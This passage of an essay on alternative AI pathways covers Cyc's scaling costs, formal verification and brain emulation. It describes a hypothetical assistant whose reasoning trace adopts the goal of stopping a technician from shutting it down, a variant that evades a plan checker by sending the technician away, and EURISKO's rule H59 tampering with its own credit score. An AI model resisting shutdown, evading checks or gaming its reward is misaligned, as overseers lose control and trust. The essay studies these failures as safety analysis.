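Liu's totals allow a rough estimate of what a much larger Cyc would have cost. The project spent $200 million on 30 million assertions, or about $6.70 each, including the software and everything else it paid for. Liu also estimates that assertions added after 2015 cost only about 70 cents each, perhaps because the team had become more efficient or because it was copying business rules that customers had already written down.

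| | Cyc as built | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 30 million | 300 million | 3 billion |
| Cost at $6.70 each | $200 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost at 70 cents each | $21 million | $210 million | $2.1 billion |
| Person-years at the past rate | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Years for a team of 50 | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |

A government that thought the threshold was real could have afforded any of these sums, but organising the work would have been harder. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell, because the work became less coherent and there were more layers of management. A project with a thousand people would have had to divide common sense into parts that different groups could write separately, and Lenat believed this required a shared set of basic concepts. Cycorp tried to recruit the public instead,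 through a free version of Cyc and an online game in which players judged whether statements were true, but later shut down both.

Cyc's count of 30 million assertions may also exaggerate how much general knowledge it contained. Lenat estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes to find, write and test. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person could produce 1,500 such rules, so 30 million would take 20,000 person-years. The whole project used a tenth of that. Unless the work became much faster than Lenat's estimate, most of the 30 million must have been entries that took less work than the carefully generalised rules his theory required. Testing the theory with 30 million such rules might therefore have taken ten times the effort.

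That gives Lenat's defenders only a little support. A Cyc with ten times as many good rules would have made fewer mistakes about statues and answered more questions from hospitals and banks. To become generally intelligent, it would also have needed the extra rules to enable it to read, and growing from one million to 30 million assertions had produced no clear sign of that. Even a hundred times the effort would most likely have produced a very large expert system that people had to keep extending by hand.

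### Joining Cyc to a language model

In his last paper, written with Marcus, Lenat proposed to get the missing ability from language models, the rival approach. They argue that any trustworthy general AI will need both a language model and a formal reasoner, each checking the other. Users should be suspicious if a language model asserts something that no logical argument supports, and equally suspicious if Cyc derives something that hardly any human text has ever described. A language model could also improve the stilted English of Cyc's explanations.

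Lenat also hoped that neural networks would translate English into CycL, which Cyc had never done reliably. This was a considerable concession, because he had held for decades that translation into logic requires common sense and that a network trained from scratch would have none. If a language model can work out what an ambiguous sentence means well enough to write it in CycL, it must already have much of the knowledge that Cyc's builders set out to supply.

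*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) still treats a resource like Cyc as an unfinished goal of the field, despite that project's failure. The group behind the paper includes Michael Witbrock, formerly one of Lenat's senior colleagues. Language models could draft the rules with very little human labor, but someone would still have to check them. If a model wrote 300 million rules and 5% were wrong, the system would contain 15 million false statements. Checking all the rules at one minute each would take five million hours, or 2,500 person-years, which is more than all the work that went into Cyc. Checking a sample would take much less time and give a good estimate of the error rate, but it would leave most of the errors in place.

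Automatic checks could reduce that work. Cyc already had a tool that flagged conflicts between a new rule and existing ones, and a second language model could review what the first had written. Such a project might well produce something close to the knowledge base Lenat imagined in 1984, at a price he could have paid. But it could begin only after somebody had built a good language model, so the symbolic route could not have arrived first this way.

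## Would a powerful symbolic system have been legible and verifiable?

Cyc never became capable enough to be dangerous, so nobody knows whether its readable rules would have kept a more powerful version safe. The assumption that they would have combines three claims: that people could read each step of a symbolic system's reasoning, that they could understand the whole system well enough to predict it, and that they could prove it safe. The case for the first claim is much stronger than the case for the other two.

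### What a trace gives an overseer

Suppose a symbolic assistant has to finish a report by Friday, but a technician plans to switch off its computer on Thursday. Its inference trace, the record of how it reached each conclusion, might look like this:

| Step | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: the report is finished on Friday | The user's instruction |
| 2 | The report will be finished only if this computer runs until Friday | The project plan |
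| 3 | Goal: this computer runs until Friday | Steps 1 and 2, with the rule "adopt as a goal whatever a goal requires" |
| 4 | The technician will switch this computer off on Thursday | The maintenance calendar |
| 5 | Goal: the technician does not switch this computer off | Steps 3 and 4, with the rule "prevent whatever would defeat a goal" |

An overseer who reads step 5 before the assistant acts can stop it. The trace also shows that the fault is in the rule behind step 5, not in anyone's instructions. The rule has no exception for decisions that belong to people. The overseer can add one, or delete step 4 and confirm that the unwanted goal disappears. A simple program could also halt every derivation that produces a goal about what a person does.

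A language model might write the same five lines, but they could differ from the calculation that determined its action. In the symbolic system, the derivation is that calculation, so the trace is faithful by construction. EURISKO, Lenat's program for inventing its own rules of thumb, was partly open to inspection in this way. It stored its control procedure as explicit concepts, so the user could ask at any moment what the current function was for, how long it usually took and why the program was running it (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*).

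A faithful trace shows the steps that led to the conclusion, but not necessarily why the program tried those steps before thousands of others. If a specialised reasoner like one of Cyc's supplies a step, the trace may show a single line for it and leave out the computation, which happened in ordinary program code.

### Words that only the reader understands

The trace is easy to read because it contains English words, but the assistant's logic doesn't use their meanings. If a programmer replaced "technician" with "G17" throughout, every inference would still work.

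In his 1976 paper *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott, who later gave up on putting common sense into logic, warned his colleagues that the names in a program can make it seem to understand more than it does. In a passage quoted by *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), he complains that researchers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" mislead people, most of all themselves. He suggests they call it "G0034" and see whether they can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a diagram recording that happiness is a state of mind. If "STATE-OF-MIND" is renamed "G1073", the diagram records only that happiness is a G1073.

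Lenat met the same problem while building EURISKO. He listed six possible meanings for the entry Size(Ships) = Large. For example, it could mean that every ship is large, that there are many ships, or that the program's data about ships takes up a lot of memory. He gave the different meanings separate places in the program, so that whoever entered the fact had to choose between them.

A large knowledge base passes McDermott's test better than a small one. If G17 has a salary, a childhood and a set of tools, and can switch off computers, a reader can make a good guess at its meaning. But a good guess may not be enough for safety. Suppose a rule forbids any plan that leads to harmed(p) for a person p, and the program sets harmed(p) to true only when p is admitted to hospital. The rule would then allow a plan that injures people far from any hospital, and an overseer reading the trace would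 find no harm recorded.

Connecting the symbols to cameras and microphones makes the difficulty worse. The best programs for recognising a person in a picture are neural networks, so a robot with the readable rule "never hit a person" would depend on an unreadable judgement about what counts as a person.

### From one decision to all of them

A trace explains one decision, usually after the system has made it. To predict what the system would do in new situations, an overseer would have to know which derivations are possible. If ten rules could apply at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps. One person reading Cyc's 30 million assertions at ten seconds each would need about 42 working years, and would still not know how the assertions combine.

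A computer could search for dangerous derivations instead, such as one that leads from the rules to the goal of stopping a technician. A systematic search will eventually find such a derivation if it exists, but may never end if it doesn't. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always decide whether a statement follows from given premises in first-order logic, the standard language for rules of this kind. A search that has found nothing after a week therefore doesn't show that no derivation exists. Designers can choose a more limited language in which the question always has an answer, but the system then can't express some things, and the answer may still take too long to compute.

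Symbolic systems keep an advantage here, because an engineer can at least state the question about the technician precisely, while nobody knows how to state it in terms of a language model's parameters. But an engineer who can state the question precisely is still far from able to predict what a powerful system will do.

### How a EURISKO rule took credit for other rules' work

A symbolic system would probably never have become powerful if people had to write every rule. A powerful one would have written most of its own rules, and EURISKO is an early example of what can happen when a system does that.

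EURISKO kept a file on each of its concepts, including its rules, with an entry called Worth that scored how valuable the concept had proved. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how the score of one weapon in the Traveller space-battle game started at 500 out of 1,000 and fell to 100 as the weapon performed poorly. The program also recorded which rules deserved credit for its work. In the log of a March 1981 run (Lenat, 1981), a task to find examples of perfect squares carries the note "CreditTo H7", where H7 is one of the rules.

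One of the first rules that EURISKO invented, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not at first understand what it was doing so well. When he monitored it closely, he found that after the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This is very close to reward misspecification. Lenat wanted Worth to measure how much a rule contributed to discoveries, but a rule could raise its score just by having its name on them. The racing boat that drove in circles earned its points within the game, whereas H59 altered the record from which the program calculated its score, which researchers now call reward tampering. EURISKO generated many rules and favoured those with high scores, which is enough to produce the problem in any kind of learning system, even without a neural network or any intent to cheat.

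Lenat found this kind of trick difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This worked for EURISKO, but the protected part has to contain everything the score depends on. If people supply some of the scores, a capable system could influence those people without touching the code.

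The readable rules helped Lenat find the cause, because he could open H59, watch it run and see exactly which line it changed. That would be very hard with a neural network. But the rules did not help him predict what H59 would do, even though he had written the program and inspected its results about every 12 hours. He noticed H59 because its score was suspiciously high. A rule falsely credited with one discovery in twenty might have gone unnoticed for much longer, especially in a system with a million rules of its own.

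Rules written by a machine might have stayed readable, because the form that made rules easier to read also made them easier to improve. When Lenat stored heuristics as large blocks of code, random changes to them almost always produced rubbish. When he divided each rule into dozens of small labelled parts, the changes usually made sense. One rule that EURISKO invented for the game Traveller can be read as advice to choose a design that is nearly, but not quite, the most extreme.

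But a readable rule can still exploit a gap in what its designers asked for. In Traveller, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, enough to keep the ship running normally. Lenat thought the program found such loopholes partly because it lacked common sense, so it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. A mathematician could have proved that its designs complied with the rulebook, but the tournament's organisers would still have wanted to change the rules, and they soon did.

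### What a proof needs

Proving that a system is safe requires a mathematical model of how the system and its surroundings behave, a specification of what counts as safe in the same mathematical terms, and a proof that the behaviour in the model always meets the specification. The best-known success is seL4, a kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the proof in 2009 and described it in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*.

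Their model described mathematically what each statement in C, the kernel's programming language, does to the computer's memory. The specification described how the kernel should respond to each request from a program. They then proved that the C code does only what the specification permits. It follows that the kernel never crashes, whatever requests other programs make. Testing cannot establish this, because it covers only the cases that somebody tries.

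| | Length | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | About 8,700 lines of C | About 2 person-years |
| The proof | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years, including 9 on reusable methods and tools |

Each line of seL4's code needed about 23 lines of proof, which a computer checked. At the rate of the 11 person-years spent on seL4 itself, a program of a million lines would need about 1,260 person-years, if the effort grows only in proportion to the code. Klein and colleagues also assumed that the hardware, about 600 lines of low-level code and the compiler, which translates C for the processor, were correct. Their model did not cover timing, so the proof does not rule out an attacker learning a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

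Proofs of this kind are possible because people carefully designed computers to move between definite states by fixed rules. Nobody has written down such rules for a hospital ward, so we can't prove what will happen there in the same way.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson illustrates the limits of verification with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain bugs would not make the onboard software fail. Their proofs did not cover parachutes, dust or defective transistors. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 40%.

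Engineers could verify a symbolic AI's inference engine, the program that applies the rules, much as they can verify a kernel. That would guarantee that every conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true or the goals acceptable. The assistant that decided to stop the technician made no logical mistake, so a verified engine would have reached the same conclusion.

Neural networks are harder to verify. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that they are difficult to prove safe because they are highly non-linear statistical models of processes that are often chaotic, such as human behaviour. Replacing the network with readable rules would remove only part of this difficulty, because the people the system dealt with would be just as unpredictable.

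### Proofs about the physical world

Several researchers nevertheless hope to extend proof from code to the effects of AI on the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), and one of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make dangerous sequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework with the same three parts as the seL4 proof: a model of how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks each proposed output against the specification. Only outputs that pass are used. The AI that proposes the outputs can be an unreadable neural network, so the framework could bring some of the hoped-for benefits of symbolic AI to the systems that companies actually build.

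Dickson thinks these hopes are far too high for the near term. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years, starting from detailed measurements of that body. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A customer who received a valid proof about a synthesis machine would also have to establish that the physical machine matched the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

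Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers Dickson and other critics. She accepts that every guarantee concerns a model and that models are imperfect, but she argues that the model has to be sound, not exact. It can leave a quantity uncertain as long as the true value always lies within the range it allows. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

For example, suppose a drone's position is known to within 1 metre, and it cannot move faster than 5 metres a second even in the strongest wind. After t seconds, it must be within 1 + 5t metres of its estimated starting position. If there is a crowd behind a fence 20 metres from there, the drone cannot reach the fence in the next 2 seconds, because it will still be within 11 metres of that position. This calculation doesn't require predicting the wind, but the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. After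 10 seconds it is 51 metres, and the model can no longer rule out a collision.

Short-term guarantees can still be useful if the system renews them. In one design Ammann describes, the verifier only checks, a couple of steps ahead, that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. It doesn't have to show that the advanced controller will always behave safely. A monitor checks whether what happens is within what the model allows, and the backup takes over if it isn't. One commenter replied that monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because if a guarantee holds only while the model is right, people have good reason to keep checking the model.

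Ammann also argues that certainty and a mere estimate are not the only options. A proof can establish an upper limit on a probability, for example that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. Dickson had argued that supporters of the approach mostly hope to prove a failure rate of zero. A proven limit of 1% would be valuable in a factory but far too high for a machine that might start a pandemic.

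Another critic thought that Dickson had chosen unfairly difficult targets, since a DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it will not make certain listed pathogens, and this requires no simulated bodies. The reply works for listed pathogens, because software can compare an order with a list, and proofs work on software. But the list would not contain a new virus that nobody had recognised as dangerous, and new viruses are a large part of what people fear from AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that modelling such biological effects would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

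People are the hardest thing to model this way. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A drone has a top speed, but nothing comparable limits what people might do after reading a paragraph. A sound model would have to allow for almost any reaction, so a strict verifier would block nearly everything an AI wrote. The approach therefore suits AI that runs power grids or vehicles much better than AI that advises, teaches or negotiates.

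### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, took up these ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple. Controlling physical systems was initially a central aim. ARIA then cancelled one of the programme's technical areas, TA2, while selecting a team to carry it out. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the programme's leadership said the remaining work on tools would now have a wider purpose, which was to support mathematical assurance in many areas, including software and hardware verification.

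According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, by 2026 the programme was focusing on the toolkit and its use in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple had moved to an advisory role. The revised plan is for groups of AI agents to produce formally verified products much faster than people can. To show what agents can already do, ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, work that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. That codebase is nearly twice as long as seL4, although rewriting a program is different from proving it correct.

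ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, so it isn't necessarily an admission that Dickson was right. Still, the programme has moved towards the kind of problem that seL4 showed to be solvable. Success would help AI safety even without proofs about the physical world, because verified software would have fewer flaws for a misbehaving AI to exploit. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making the AI itself safe.

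### A network proposes and a checker verifies

Mathematics shows what this division of labour can achieve. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check the answer with one multiplication. Similarly, finding a proof may take years, but a program can check a fully written-out proof line by line. Lean is a widely used language and program for this purpose. Its small core of code checks whether each step is valid, so users have to trust that core but not whoever wrote the proof.

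AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaZero. The network proposes steps in Lean, and Lean accepts or rejects them. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. A second system solved a fourth, which gave them 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof spent up to three days on some of them, far longer than the contestants had.

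The checker also provides a reward that is hard to game. A network rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts is not rewarded for an argument that merely sounds convincing. AlphaProof's network can submit proofs to the checker but cannot change it, so it cannot raise its score as H59 did, by altering the record of its own success. Barring bugs in Lean, even a deceptive network could not get a false theorem accepted.

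The same check works for research mathematics. A mathematician can rely on a theorem that Lean has checked without following its proof, which may be too long or too strange for anyone to read comfortably. If an AI wrote a proof only in ordinary prose, it could still contain errors that someone would have to find by reading it. Lean-checked proofs are nearly the reverse of what Lenat offered with Cyc, where people could read the reasoning but nobody could prove much about the system.

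Someone still has to make sure that Lean has checked the right statement. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A theorem with a minus sign may therefore differ from the one its author had in mind, and Lean will still accept a correct proof of it. McDermott's warning about names applies here too, although a one-line statement is much easier to read carefully than a thousand-line proof.

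Outside mathematics and software, it is often impossible to write a formal statement for a checker to verify. There is no formula for good legal advice or a kind reply to a frightened patient. For such work, some supporters of neurosymbolic systems propose a looser combination of neural and symbolic methods. Gaur and Sheth (2023), in *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*, argue that joining language models to explicit medical knowledge would make the models safer and easier to explain. They asked GPT-3.5 a worried question about a relationship 20 times, in different words, and got 6 undesirable answers. Their remedy includes rewarding models for text that agrees with clinical guidelines and other written knowledge.

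Such guidance may well improve the answers, and clinicians can read the guidelines themselves. But a score for agreement with a guideline rewards text that resembles good practice, whereas Lean rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it is. A model trained on that score could learn to produce text that only resembles good practice, much as H59 learned to collect credit.

The same problem would arise with the assistant that has a report to finish. A checker could reject every plan that explicitly aimed to stop the technician, but it would accept a plan to book the technician for an urgent job across town on Thursday, unless its world model could predict what the technician would otherwise have done.

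## Could brain emulation have arrived before designed AI?

Brain emulation would copy a brain that has already learned what every adult knows. Lenat's team spent decades writing that knowledge down, and game-trained agents would have needed simulated worlds rich enough to teach it. Robin Hanson favoured emulation in 2008 because he thought engineers could copy a brain without understanding the mind. If he was wrong, emulation was unlikely to come first, because engineers could have used the understanding they needed for copying to design an AI instead.

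### Scan, interpret, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, divides the work into three steps. Engineers would first scan the brain. With existing techniques they would do this after death, by hardening the tissue chemically, cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. The workshop's participants thought the images would have to show details about 5 nanometres wide, because the thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less.

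Next, software would follow each neuron from slice to slice and find its synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal each other. It would also have to estimate each cell's type and each synapse's strength from the images. Finally, a computer would start from the resulting database of parts and repeatedly apply rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. A simulated body would supply sensations and carry out movements.

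Sandberg and Bostrom agree with Hanson that engineers could emulate a brain with little understanding of the whole. This works only if details below a certain size affect the rest of the brain in a simple way. Programmers who emulate an old computer rely on such a cut-off when they reproduce its logic and ignore the electric currents in its chips. Nobody knows whether the brain has a cut-off or, if it does, where it lies. Most workshop participants expected to find it at one of three levels of detail.

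| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million | Running time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 | 116 days |
| Also the electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 | 17 minutes |
| Also the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each part | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 | 1 second |

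The last column assumes that the emulation thinks at human speed and that pre-training a modern language model takes roughly 10²⁵ operations, the figure Toby Ord gives. The years are the 2008 forecasts, and the earlier one in each pair assumes that costs fall as fast as they had for supercomputers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second, a range that the three levels do not fully cover.

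At the first level, computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that a simplified model of a mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million operations per second. At that rate, 10¹¹ human neurons would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, a little less than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure. Researchers have already run simulations approaching this size on large computing clusters, though without a real human wiring diagram. Memory and the speed of communication between chips now limit such simulations more than processing power does.

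### What the wiring diagrams have shown

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, the complete diagram of its neural connections, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand. Forty years later, nobody has a model that reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but its neurons get no sensory feedback from its body. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model with 136 of the neurons, added that feedback, and its simulated worm zigzags up a chemical gradient.

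The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how they affect each other. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few worm neurons, so modellers fit the missing values or borrow them from other animals. In a 2023 experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues also describe, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the response across 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch.

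Another group trained networks to predict the worm's brain activity directly, using recordings from 284 worms. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. If the trend the group found continued, extending them to about two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The fruit fly has given better results. The FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model of very simple neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and adjusted only one number, which scaled all the connections together. The model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming.

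Adjusting one number cannot produce 149 correct predictions, so the wiring must account for most of the model's accuracy. This supports the idea that engineers can reproduce behaviour from a wiring map without first understanding it. But feeding and grooming depend on fairly short, well-studied circuits. The model's neurons were also silent until stimulated, and the model left out the slower chemical signals that change a fly's mood or appetite.

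These maps are tiny beside a human brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on Sandberg and Bostrom's round figures.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Human neurons, as a multiple | Human synapses, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole worm (1986) | 300 | 5,000 | 330 million | 200 billion |
| Adult fly brain (2024) | 140,000 | 50 million | 700,000 | 20 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (2025) | 120,000 | 523 million | 800,000 | 2 million |

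A newer map adds the male fly's nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) called this map the largest brain map to date. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons in it. Researchers have also imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and have fully checked 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

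The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $10 trillion. The cost per neuron would have to fall to ten cents to bring the total down to $10 billion. Most of the cost used to be human labour. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the software's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better software has since made correction about as cheap as imaging. If that holds for a whole brain, a mouse connectome would cost well under $1 billion.

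Recording what neurons do is harder to scale up, because technicians can spend years on a dead brain but must record a living one without damaging it and within the time the animal can tolerate. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch each signal. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. In people, researchers can record only tiny regions during medical treatment. An emulation of a person would therefore depend on inferring what each neuron does from how it looks, which nobody can yet do reliably. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away".

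### The fly that Eon called an upload

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly searching a sandpit for pieces of banana and occasionally stopping to groom itself. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes a display of dancing dots beside the fly, captioned "simultaneous brain emulation". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that this was "in our view, a real uploaded animal".

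Lifelike movement is not enough to justify that claim. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would remember the event or find that it had forgotten it.

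Eon had joined a fly connectome to existing models of the fly's body and part of its visual system, and had used reinforcement learning to make them work together. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team tested this approach by connecting a worm's connectome to a virtual fly and training the combination in a similar way. The virtual fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thought that almost any random network might do as well. Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether its own model was better than a random network.

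Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and preferred to call it an embodied model. A peer reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, the paper by Brunton's team, described Eon's talk of "brain uploading" as deceptive. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, called for agreed definitions and measures of success.

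Brunton's result also suggests a simple test for future claims of brain emulation. Researchers can replace the animal's wiring with random wiring and repeat the training. If the behaviour survives, it came from the training. Shiu's 2024 model had almost nothing to train, so it is better evidence for emulation than Eon's video.

### Why brain-like AI would probably have come first

Emulating a person requires a good model of how neurons learn, because an emulation that could not form memories would be of little use after the first few minutes. But anyone who has that model can put the same learning rules into a new network and train it without scanning anybody. The result would be brain-like AI, which uses the brain's methods but has no particular person's memories or character. Nick Bostrom calls this technology coupling, where progress towards one technology predictably leads to another.

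Brain-like AI also requires less understanding of the brain than emulation does. An emulation has to get nearly every important part of the brain right, whereas engineers who only want intelligence can replace the parts they don't understand with something artificial. Suppose there are ten such parts, and scientists have an 80% chance of understanding each one by a certain date. If the chances are independent, they have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of understanding all ten and about an 88% chance of understanding at least seven. If any seven are enough for brain-like AI, it is about eight times as likely as emulation to be possible by then. These numbers are invented, but the less demanding project would be more likely to be possible by then with any numbers of this kind.

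Hanson would answer that engineers can copy what they do not understand, and the 2024 fly model gives him some support. But Sandberg and Bostrom themselves say that emulation requires some functional understanding, because researchers have to know which data matter and whether the model is working. The worm supports their caution, since its wiring has been available since 1986 and modellers are still trying to find out which of the missing details they need.

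### Eth's three pathways

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares the safety of three pathways: AI that people design from the ground up, brain-like AI, and emulation. He argues that safety plotted against similarity to the human brain forms a J-shaped curve. On this curve, designed AI is the least similar to the brain and moderately safe. Brain-like AI is the least safe, because borrowing from the brain makes a system messier and harder to align with chosen values. Emulation is the safest, because only a nearly complete copy of the brain brings human values with it. The curve summarises his argument and is not based on measurements.

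Eth takes the low ranking of brain-like AI from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom concluded that even someone who considers emulation safest might do better to promote designed AI, because a push for emulation could produce brain-like AI instead. He also pointed out that a world with emulations first would still have to get through the later arrival of more powerful designed AI. Eth thinks emulated researchers would manage that second transition better than we could, provided they were trustworthy.

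He proposes changing the order of arrival with nanoscale neural probes, which could record chemical and electrical activity inside living brain cells. He argues that much of the brain's information processing happens within cells and synapses. An electron microscope can show the structure of a dead synapse but not its activity, MRI scanners are too coarse, and fine electrodes reach only a few cells at a time. Probes could supply the missing detail, which emulation needs more than brain-like AI does. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought that automated scanning of dead tissue and laboratory experiments on neurons might be enough.

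Eth acknowledges that probes would also speed up brain-like AI, but he still expects them to help because emulation and brain-like AI would probably arrive close together. Suppose brain-like AI is 30 years away and emulation is 33. If probes bring brain-like AI forward by 5 years and emulation by 10, emulation arrives first, after 23 years instead of 25. But if emulation were 50 years away, it would arrive after 40 years, still 15 years behind brain-like AI, and the probes would have brought the least safe technology closer without changing the order. Eth's case therefore depends on the gap being small, which the worm's history suggests it isn't.

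### Is partial progress harmful?

Some people who worry about AI go further than Bostrom and think that emulation research does harm unless it succeeds almost completely. They accept that an emulated person could be very valuable. But a project that has solved half the problem has already produced models of neurons and tools for copying pieces of cortex, which AI developers can use at once. The work would be hard to keep secret because it needs many specialists over many years. The project is also far more likely to stall partway than to finish.

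They also worry about using machine learning to fill gaps in a model, because training it to perform well can make it more capable without making it more like the person it is meant to copy. Eon's fly and Brunton's sphinx are small examples of this, since training made both walk whether or not the brain was right. A human emulation with many such repairs might pass for the original person over half a minute, then diverge as its artificial parts kept learning differently from the person's brain.

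This is a serious objection to emulating people first, but its strength depends on how well other approaches to AI are working. Brain research has so far contributed little to the most capable AI systems, and developers who can already reach powerful AI through language models gain less from a partial model of cortex. The harm would have been greatest if designed AI had stalled and brain research had been the fastest way forward, which is also the only case in which emulation had much chance of arriving first.

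Mapping the brain's connections may be less risky than the rest of the work. One theory holds that the cortex and a few other large regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specific circuits for innate drives, including those behind compassion and other social feelings. If so, a map of the cortex would mostly record what one individual had learned, and would reveal only indirectly how the learning works. A map of the hypothalamus would help explain where human motives come from, which the designers of a brain-like AI would badly need to know. Faster mapping would therefore help safety more than capability. It would also produce a complete human connectome before anyone understood the brain well enough to use it, so emulation might follow soon after brain-like AI.

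That argument is plausible, but it relies on a division of the brain that neuroscientists have not established. A connectome also leaves out most of the chemistry that made the worm so hard to model. Even with a connectome, engineers might be able to build brain-like AI years before they could emulate a brain.

### What would have had to change

For emulation to come first, somebody would have had to scan a human brain and work out how to run it before about 2018, when language models began to dominate AI. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain came only in 2024. Few people were working on the problem, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that even now fewer than 500 people worldwide are directly pursuing emulation. Money alone would not have been enough. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with about €1 billion for a decade, produced useful tools and data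 but no emulation.

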